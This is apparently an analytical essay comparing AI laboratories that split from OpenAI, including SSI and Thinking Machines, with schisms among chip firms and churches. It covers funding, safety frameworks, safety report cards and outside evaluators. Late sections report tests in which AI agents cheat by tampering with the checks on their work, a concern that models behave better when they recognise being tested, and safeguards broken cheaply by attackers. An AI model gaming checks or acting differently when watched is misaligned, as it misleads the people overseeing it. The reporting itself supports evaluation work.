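Sutskever and his co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, set out their plan for Safe Superintelligence in *Superintelligence is within reach*. The company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. They promised no distraction by "management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that would shield their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but offered no measure that outsiders could use to check whether safety was ahead.

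Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would stay out of the "competitive rat race" and "not do anything else" until it had built safe superintelligence, according to GZERO Media. He said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not content moderation.

Sutskever never publicly presented the new company as a protest against OpenAI. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Fortune (2024) nevertheless contrasted the launch with OpenAI's change into an effectively commercial enterprise, which Altman had justified as a way "to pay the bills" for computing. Judging from the new company's promise, the disputed point seems to be whether a laboratory can make very powerful AI safe while also selling products. The promise is easier to check than most founding principles, because anyone can see whether the company sells a product.

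Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although it had released nothing to the public. One of the new investors was Alphabet, Google's owner, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Sutskever had left Google ten years earlier to help found OpenAI as an alternative to it.

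In mid-2025 Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever refused, but Gross, a co-founder who was then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Sutskever replaced him and Levy became president. Sutskever later said that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta, which let Gross turn some of his stake into cash, and that nobody else from the company had gone there. He was responding to a suggestion that a chief executive would hardly leave a company that was making breakthroughs, so he had a reason to attribute the departure to money.

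### Sutskever's interview of November 2025

The suggestion came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever at length in November 2025. Patel also asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding the daily competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because he thought it valuable for the most powerful AI to be out in the world, where people could see it. He guessed it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people.

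Sutskever's view on this had changed over the previous year. He now believed that most people, including most of those who work on AI, cannot imagine much more powerful systems from a description, so developers have to show them the systems. He said this might affect his company's plans. Patel added that engineers had made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and correcting the failures. Sutskever answered that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the question was what it would release first.

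Patel pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already defended their releases by arguing that weaker systems let the public prepare for stronger ones. Sutskever had therefore moved toward the argument of OpenAI, the company he had left, on the point that set his own company apart, though his company's conduct had not changed. Jacob Coxon describes the reverse at Anthropic, where the staff kept their beliefs about the danger and raced anyway.

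Sutskever also described superintelligence in a way that would make the founding promise easier to keep. He compared it to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job quickly, and he expected it to keep learning by trial and error after its release. Under that definition, the company could release an unfinished system, improve it in use and still call it the one product. His reasons were technical, mainly that people also learn most of what they know on the job, and the definition may well be right. But he had interpreted a founding word flexibly before, in his 2016 email about the "Open" in OpenAI. Scottish ministers likewise kept assenting to the Westminster Confession long after many had stopped accepting all of it.

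Patel also pressed Sutskever on funding, citing public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the bigger companies need most of their computing to serve customers, and that products also take up engineers, salespeople and much of the research staff. He said these companies split what remains for research among many projects. He also argued that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest computer, since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he had helped build, ran on two GPUs. When Patel asked how the company would eventually make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself".

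The argument about computing supports the founding principle well, because it implies that having no product is an advantage in research. But it applies only to testing ideas. Sutskever accepted that building the best possible system takes much more computing, especially if everyone uses similar methods.

He also expected "a convergence of strategies" among laboratories as AI became visibly more powerful. He predicted that companies would become much more worried about safety, start talking to one another, and all want their first superintelligence to care about people, though he preferred one that cared about all sentient life. He thought their technical approaches would probably converge as well. This reasoning resembles the updating rule in Klepper and Thompson's model, where clearer evidence shrinks a disagreement faster. But evidence can do this only if the companies have the same goal,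 and much of the quarrel between AI laboratories has been over who should be in charge, which a more powerful model would not settle.

### The Nvidia deal and the August rumour

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia (2026), which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence would get Nvidia's next generation of machines, Vera Rubin, and increase its computing power "by an order of magnitude". Nvidia did not say how much it had invested or when the increase would happen. Bloomberg put the deal at several billion dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and FutureSearch put it at $5 billion.

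If that figure is right, Nvidia has supplied about $5 billion of the $8 billion SSI has raised. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Nvidia would probably get its money back when SSI bought Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence after seeing research that the company had kept from almost everyone else. Sutskever said the work was "worthy of scaling up". In 2017 he had wanted to scale up OpenAI in a similar way, and OpenAI set up its for-profit company less than two years later. Safe Superintelligence doesn't have to repeat that step because it has been a company with investors from the start. But the deal shows that it still needs hardware even without making products, and the same need pushed OpenAI toward Microsoft.

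In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in Safe Superintelligence, said that the company was about to launch its first model. Globes reported on 26 August that the launch could come by early the next week, and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. It also repeated speculation that the model could change its own weights as it read, and so keep learning after its training ended. An AI consultant interviewed by Globes doubted that this would make the model safer, because constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways. If so, tests before release would also be less useful for predicting its later behavior.

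Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product or research paper and given no public demonstration by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The last post on the company's updates page was the Nvidia announcement. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 38% in August and lowered it to 5% by mid-November.

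The promise has therefore lasted longer than the roughly two years between Anthropic's founding and when it began offering Claude. It has also been easy to keep, because Sutskever's company has about 50 employees and $8 billion and doesn't need customers yet. He has not had to choose between the promise and the company's survival.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati said only that she was leaving OpenAI to have time and space for her own exploration, and gave no reason of principle. She described Thinking Machines Lab as a research and product company that would make AI easier to understand and customise and share much of its research. According to Wikiwand's *Thinking Machines Lab*, the company is a public benefit corporation, the same legal form that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

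In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, which Fortune called the largest seed round, or first major investment, in Silicon Valley's history. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, both of which had also backed Safe Superintelligence, along with Nvidia's rival AMD and the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Murati received a board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors combined, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*.

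Thinking Machines Lab released its first product that autumn. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to do a particular job better. According to Sacra, which publishes profiles of private companies, customers supply the data and write their own training procedure, and Tinker runs it on the company's machines. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley were early users, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

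Thinking Machines Lab released a model of its own, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them at a time, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). Anyone can download and change the parameters. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and intended it for businesses to adapt. A smaller version came out the same day, and Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November.

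This sets Thinking Machines apart from OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed. The chip companies Linear Technology and Cypress differed from their parents in a similar way, by entering markets the parents did not want. Murati did not need to accuse OpenAI of anything to see that some customers would want a model they could own and alter.

Thinking Machines has found it harder to raise more money. In late 2025 it was reportedly seeking $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation. In early September 2026 it was discussing a round of $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) then relayed a higher figure of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Two months later the company was still preparing the round,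 at $5 billion and a $40 billion valuation, according to the Russian report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). After a year in which it had released three models, Thinking Machines was seeking a valuation a fifth lower than before.

Nvidia is also important to Thinking Machines. In March 2026 the two companies agreed that Thinking Machines would install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin machines, starting in early 2027. Forkast argued that Nvidia was becoming the investor that decides which AI laboratories survive, and on what terms. That describes the younger companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, fairly well, but it may overstate Nvidia's power over OpenAI or Anthropic, which have other large backers and a great deal of revenue.

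### Zoph and Metz go back

Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and their colleague Sam Schoenholz went with them. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta a few months earlier. Lilian Weng, a fourth co-founder, left later, reportedly also for OpenAI. By November about a third of the team had left, according to Statsenko's report.

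OpenAI reabsorbed two of Thinking Machines' founders, Zoph and Metz, without having to buy the company. Thinking Machines kept its name, its products and Murati, and released its first models after the two had left.

None of the eight engineers who left Shockley's laboratory to found Fairchild went back, but the laboratory was failing, whereas OpenAI in 2026 was much larger and richer than the company Zoph and Metz had started. The Free Church of Scotland rejoined its parent only after the parent had conceded the points in dispute. Zoph and Metz had not left OpenAI over a public disagreement about how it should be run, so they returned without needing any concessions. Returning is much harder to explain for someone who has publicly accused a former employer of endangering people.

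A stated principle doesn't keep everyone at a company, however. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic and less than a year later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which had no comparable principle.

### Whether the principle made a difference

The table applies the five questions to both companies, as things stood in late 2026.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
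|---|---|---|
| Disputed point | Kept in practice, though Sutskever is less sure of it | None stated |
| Funding | Venture investors, Alphabet and above all Nvidia | Venture investors and Nvidia |
| Working methods | Secret research, no products | Sells a training service and releases models to download |
| Government | Little is public | Murati can outvote the other directors |
| People moving back | One co-founder to Meta, none known to have returned to OpenAI | At least two co-founders to OpenAI |
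| Outcome so far | Difference, untested | Some founders reabsorbed, company continues |

Sutskever and Murati had both seen OpenAI's board dismiss a chief executive who then returned to the job. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati discussed that episode in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, and argued that AI has too few structural checks. The governance of her own company, Thinking Machines, is hard to reconcile with that argument, because its directors cannot outvote her on anything, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit can remove directors.

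The principle clearly affected products. Both companies had enough talent and money to build a product quickly, but Thinking Machines began selling one within a year and Safe Superintelligence still has none. The promise is the obvious explanation, although a company whose research was going badly would also have nothing to show, and only Nvidia and perhaps a few other investors have seen the research. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that the company will release nothing through 2028, a 30% chance that its first release by then will be a paper or demonstration, and about a 28% chance that it will be a model or product for people to use. Only a model or product would raise the question of whether Sutskever had broken his word, and the answer would depend on whether he called it a superintelligence.

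The principle did not put investors off. Safe Superintelligence has raised about four times as much as Thinking Machines with about half the staff, or roughly $160 million per employee against $20 million. Sutskever's reputation probably explains more of this than the promise does. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the investment, he talked about AlexNet and Sutskever's breakthroughs. In Iannaccone's account of strict churches, a burdensome rule drives away half-committed people. Safe Superintelligence's principle was no burden to those who invested at a valuation of $5 billion, because their shares were worth six times as much within months, so it can't have done much to select investors who believed in it. The principle also didn't attract a different kind of backer, since both companies ended up depending on Nvidia.

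Staff departures give the principle its best support. Researchers at Safe Superintelligence give up publishing and have no product, which should attract mainly people who believe in the project. The company is publicly known to have lost one co-founder, while Thinking Machines has lost at least four. But other explanations are just as plausible. Safe Superintelligence employees hold shares that rose in value very fast, which gives them a strong reason to stay. A secretive company of 50 people can also lose several of them without anyone reporting it. Sutskever did say that only Gross had left, but he was talking about moves to Meta, and he said it in November 2025.

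The numbers are also too small to show much. If Thinking Machines had six co-founders and Safe Superintelligence three, five of the nine have left. If those departures had been random, Safe Superintelligence would have lost no more than one of its three founders about 40% of the time. Counting founders also leaves out how the two companies began. Sutskever chose to found his company on a principle and Murati didn't, and people who make such different choices probably differ in other ways that affect who joins them and who stays.

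## How alike the laboratories are in late 2026

Outside measurements of AI laboratories mostly omit Safe Superintelligence, which has released no model to test, and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first only in July 2026. They cover Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and several also cover xAI. xAI is a splinter laboratory too, because Elon Musk founded it in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, and presented it as a corrective to OpenAI.

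### Safety frameworks

Anthropic, the youngest of the three laboratories, was the first to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But the idea came from METR, which proposed such policies earlier in 2023 and has since compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

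In the March 2025 edition, METR found that three policies it compared had much in common. All three companies planned to test their models at similar points, typically before release, during training and after release, and expected to revise their policies as they learned more. They also intended to explore oversight by outsiders or by their boards, an intention that was easy to share because it commits a company to very little.

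At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by late 2025, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the others, including Mistral, had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Neither Naver nor G42 descends from OpenAI, so having a framework doesn't show that a company has a tie to it.

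The law now pushes companies the same way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies, reported that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

The frameworks still differ in who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are good enough. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It asked all three laboratories to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones.

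The laboratories' safety frameworks have also grown alike by becoming weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Anthropic became more like OpenAI, the company it split from, but Meta moved in the same direction without having that tie, so competition explains the change better than shared origin does.

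By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced work, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company offered to stop first.

### Report cards

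The institute's index also grades the laboratories. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and a company survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the survey, but xAI did not. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six domains, then averaged the six results to get an overall score out of 4.3, where a C+ starts at 2.3.

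| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | D+ or lower |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| Overall, summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
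| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes a magazine article on the first edition. Between that edition and winter 2025, OpenAI closed most of its gap with Anthropic, mainly by raising its own grade. It then slipped to a C, 0.02 short of a C+. The drop is weak evidence that OpenAI got worse, because it was small and the institute had just added two indicators, one for safety incidents and one for military use.

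In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025, Anthropic had the best score in every domain. By the following summer OpenAI led in risk assessment, a subject its splinter Anthropic is known for, because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. OpenAI is furthest behind in governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.

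Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in existential safety, which concerns how a company plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. This is probably the domain closest to Anthropic's founding purpose. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. Anthropic got a better grade than OpenAI in safety frameworks, but a company can write down its procedures carefully and still not know how to control such AI.

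Military work counts against all of the leading laboratories in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but reviewers still criticised it for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI on military work but has not gone as far.

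xAI failed, and its grade has fallen since winter 2025. By the panel's grades it is much less careful than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the two laboratories Musk had criticised. A founder's public worry about safety is evidently a poor guide to what the founder's next laboratory will do.

The grades have obvious weaknesses. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and cannot check it, so a company that writes a lot about its precautions has an advantage over one that takes precautions without publicising them. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's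 own survey, neither of which measures how safe a laboratory is. The evidence also stops before the autumn, when the laboratories began letting outsiders in.

### What outside evaluators may publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI, the company Anthropic split from, would do the same (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

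Anthropic set out its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

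These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it removed nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers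 but will also publish some findings.

The agreements differ most in what the evaluators can tell the public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
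| Other limits on publishing | The company decides what fits the categories | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can still disclose | Whether it thinks a removal was justified | How removals and refusals affected its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI declined |

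Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will be able to test at least one internal model, but it can't publish results about internal models. This is a serious limit, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued.

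Apollo's own terms are stronger. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not fulfill Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

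Anthropic's arrangement is more open on paper, but the public still has to take a lot on trust. Although Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, METR could still publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects to the whole idea of METR as a check. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties with people at the AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of them. Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore weak, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The objection also applies to OpenAI's arrangements, because METR works there too.

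The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is narrowing, with Anthropic setting the terms and OpenAI partly following. Which company went first may soon matter less. Both have linked their arrangements to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier laboratories until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. After that, a laboratory that lets evaluators in will be complying with a government deadline, so only the terms it gives them will be evidence of its principles.

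### How the models behave

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The results depended more on the model than on the company. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while several of OpenAI's other models looked more worrying than either Claude model tested.

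Anthropic explained that its tests put models in simulated situations that are difficult and high-stakes, often over long conversations. Such tests can catch behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, but they don't measure how often it occurs there, and the laboratory that writes a test decides which failures to look for. Anthropic thought comparing notes would help, because no single team could try every useful scenario.

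Outside organisations have since run the same tests on several companies' models. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while FAR.AI broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. OpenAI, the parent, and Anthropic, the splinter, resemble each other in this test and differ from everyone else in it. Some of the resemblance seems to come from OpenAI moving closer to Anthropic. Anthropic introduced its filters against weapons-related questions in May 2025, and OpenAI added comparable safeguards to its ChatGPT agent two months later.

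The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated, which can include tampering with the checks on their work.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
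| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's model behaved better on this test than the model from Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, by 3.3 percentage points. But Google's two models are almost 55 points apart, so the laboratory alone is a poor predictor of how a model behaves. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that models with openly available weights fared worst.

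If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, each one makes up 4% of the runs. A score of 4.1% could then come from a model that cheats nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. The first problem would be easier to find and fix, while the second would be harder to guard against because users would have no warning of when the model might cheat.

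The word "independent" in Whitehead's title needs some qualification. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, which will receive Transluce's full report. This tie does not make the figures wrong, and OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may well be real. But it is relevant to any comparison of those two companies, and the result would deserve more weight if someone without such a tie repeated it.

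A test like this gives every model the same tasks, so nobody has to rely on the companies' own descriptions of their models. It can't show whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that Apollo Research lists among the main limits of outside testing. It also reveals little about the company behind the model, such as whether anyone monitors the agents the company uses internally or what the company does when one misbehaves.

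Cheating is also a poor test of whether Anthropic has kept its founders' position. Customers do not want an agent that fakes its results, so every company has a commercial reason to reduce cheating, whatever it believes about the dangers of AI. The founders' quarrel was over what a laboratory should do when safety requires it to give something up. The tracker is too new to show a trend, and the 2025 exercise used different tests on much older models, so it remains uncertain whether the two companies' models are becoming more alike.

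### Movement of staff

People have moved between the laboratories in both directions, but unevenly. The May 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

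Some of the imbalance may come from the difference in size between the two companies. If the ratio counts people, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, then an engineer at OpenAI was a little under three times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. That would still be a clear preference, but a much weaker one. Anthropic was also growing and hiring quickly, and its shares were rising in value, so the figures don't prove that people moved because of its principles.

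The movement of researchers between laboratories probably makes their methods more alike, because researchers take what they know with them. Fairchild's engineers did the same after 1957, although at Anthropic the transfer has continued for years after the founders arrived. The movement could also make the laboratories less alike on safety, the disputed point. If the people at OpenAI who care most about safety are the most likely to leave for Anthropic, each departure makes OpenAI a little less cautious. Jan Leike's move in 2024 was a prominent example.

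SignalFire's count is already old, since it predates the return of two Thinking Machines founders to OpenAI in January 2026 and Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Once Anthropic's employees can easily sell their shares, they will have one less reason to stay. People who joined because the company was growing fast may also behave differently from those who joined because they agreed with its founders.

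## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table puts the five questions to eleven splits, three among chip firms, four among churches and four among AI laboratories.

| New body and parent | Disputed point | Funding like the parent's? | Methods like the parent's? | Government like the parent's? | Did founders go back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild, from Shockley, 1957 | Kept | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Difference, until the parent closed |
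| Amelco and Signetics, from Fairchild, 1961 | Kept; parent came round | Amelco yes, Signetics no | Yes | Unclear | None known | Convergence |
| Intel, from Fairchild, 1968 | Kept | No | Partly | No | None known | Lasting difference |
| Methodists, from the Church of England, 1784–95 | Kept on ordination | No | Yes, in time | Partly | No; reunion votes failed | Convergence without reunion |
| Free Church of Scotland, 1843 | Kept; parent conceded | No, then closer | Yes, in time | Yes | Nearly the whole church, in 1929 | Convergence, then reabsorption |
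| Orthodox Presbyterians, 1936 | Kept; parent moved away | Yes | No | Yes | Not as a body | Lasting difference |
| Global Methodists, 2022 | Kept; parent moved away | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Too early | Difference so far |
| OpenAI, against Google, 2015 | Mostly dropped | Partly | Yes | Partly | A few early staff | Convergence |
| Anthropic, from OpenAI, 2021 | Partly kept | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | Partial convergence so far |
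| Safe Superintelligence, from OpenAI, 2024 | Kept, untested | Yes | No | Little is public | None known | Difference so far |
| Thinking Machines Lab, from OpenAI, 2025 | None stated | Yes | Partly | No | At least two | Some founders reabsorbed |

The position that caused a split usually outlasted the other differences between the groups. It survived in eight of the eleven cases, counting Safe Superintelligence, whose promise is still untested. Only OpenAI gave up most of its position. Founders seldom returned to the parent organization, and those who returned soonest came from Thinking Machines, the only splinter that had no public quarrel with its parent.

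### What sets off a split

Brittain and Freeman reported in 1986 that Silicon Valley chip firms were more likely to produce spin-offs after a company from outside the industry bought them or after they hired a chief executive from outside. Klepper, who describes their finding, could not retest it because only nine of his 27 parent firms were acquired, mostly late in the period, and he had no full record of changes of chief executive.

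Klepper and Thompson report that spin-offs also became more common around such takeovers in the car, laser and biotechnology industries. When the buyer was already in the industry, the spin-off rate rose in cars and lasers but not in chips or biotechnology. A study of the whole Danish private sector found more spin-offs at firms that had recently changed their chief executive.

But many important splits happened without a change of control. Of the 13 leading Silicon Valley spin-offs that Klepper and Thompson list, only four (Electronic Arrays, AMD, VLSI and LSI Logic) followed a takeover or an outside appointment. National and Intersil came out of firms whose owners had always been in another business. The other seven, including Fairchild, Intel and Signetics, came out of disputes over products, research or personalities with no recent change at the top. Spin-offs could still be more common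 after a change of control, since a list of famous cases leaves out all the firms that changed hands and lost nobody.

The evidence from churches about changes of control is weaker than it first looks. Sutton and Chaves found a fivefold difference in the rate of schism between the year after a founding or merger and the year after a schism, but mergers contribute little to it. When they estimated the effect of mergers separately, the results suggested fewer schisms just after a merger, but were so uncertain that the researchers treated mergers and foundings alike. A founding isn't a change of control, because a new denomination has no earlier leadership to replace.

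The historical examples are more persuasive. American Quakers split in 1827 after one party objected to an increasingly centralized leadership, and the National Baptist Convention split in 1915 when it tried to increase its control over its publishing board. In both cases existing leaders tried to exercise more power than before. The Orthodox Presbyterians are an exception. A church should be least likely to split just after leaving another, with a risk well below 1% a year, but they split within months of their founding.

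At OpenAI, Amodei's group left at the end of 2020, about a year and a half after Microsoft's first investment, and Sutskever and Murati left within a year of the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The evidence linking departures to the board crisis is much stronger than the evidence linking them to the Microsoft investment, because Sutskever was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and Murati had briefly held Altman's job. Amodei has denied leaving because of the Microsoft deal, and accounts of that quarrel are mostly about who reported to whom.

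The timing could also be a coincidence, because control of OpenAI changed so often. Musk left the board in February 2018, the for-profit company and Microsoft's money came in 2019, and the crisis came in 2023. The 18-month periods after these events together cover 45 of the 105 months between OpenAI's launch and Murati's exit, so someone who left on a random date would have had a 43% chance of seeming to react to one of them. Musk also fits the pattern badly, because he left after failing to win control but did not found xAI until five years later.

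In most of the departures, including those of Shockley's engineers, Chalmers, Machen and Amodei, the people who left had tried to influence a decision and learned that somebody else would make it. This pattern is less specific than a change of control, and it is partly true by definition, since people who win an argument have little reason to leave. It also doesn't predict what happens after a split. The Free Church and the Orthodox Presbyterians both left after a higher authority had overruled them, but only the Free Church went back.

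### When a splinter and its parent grow alike

Evidence mostly affects how fast a dispute fades. Within about five years, sales had shown that there was a market for integrated circuits, and Fairchild took them up. Evidence of that kind could not settle whether John Wesley had the right to ordain ministers, and doubts about those ordinations still blocked a reunion in 1972.

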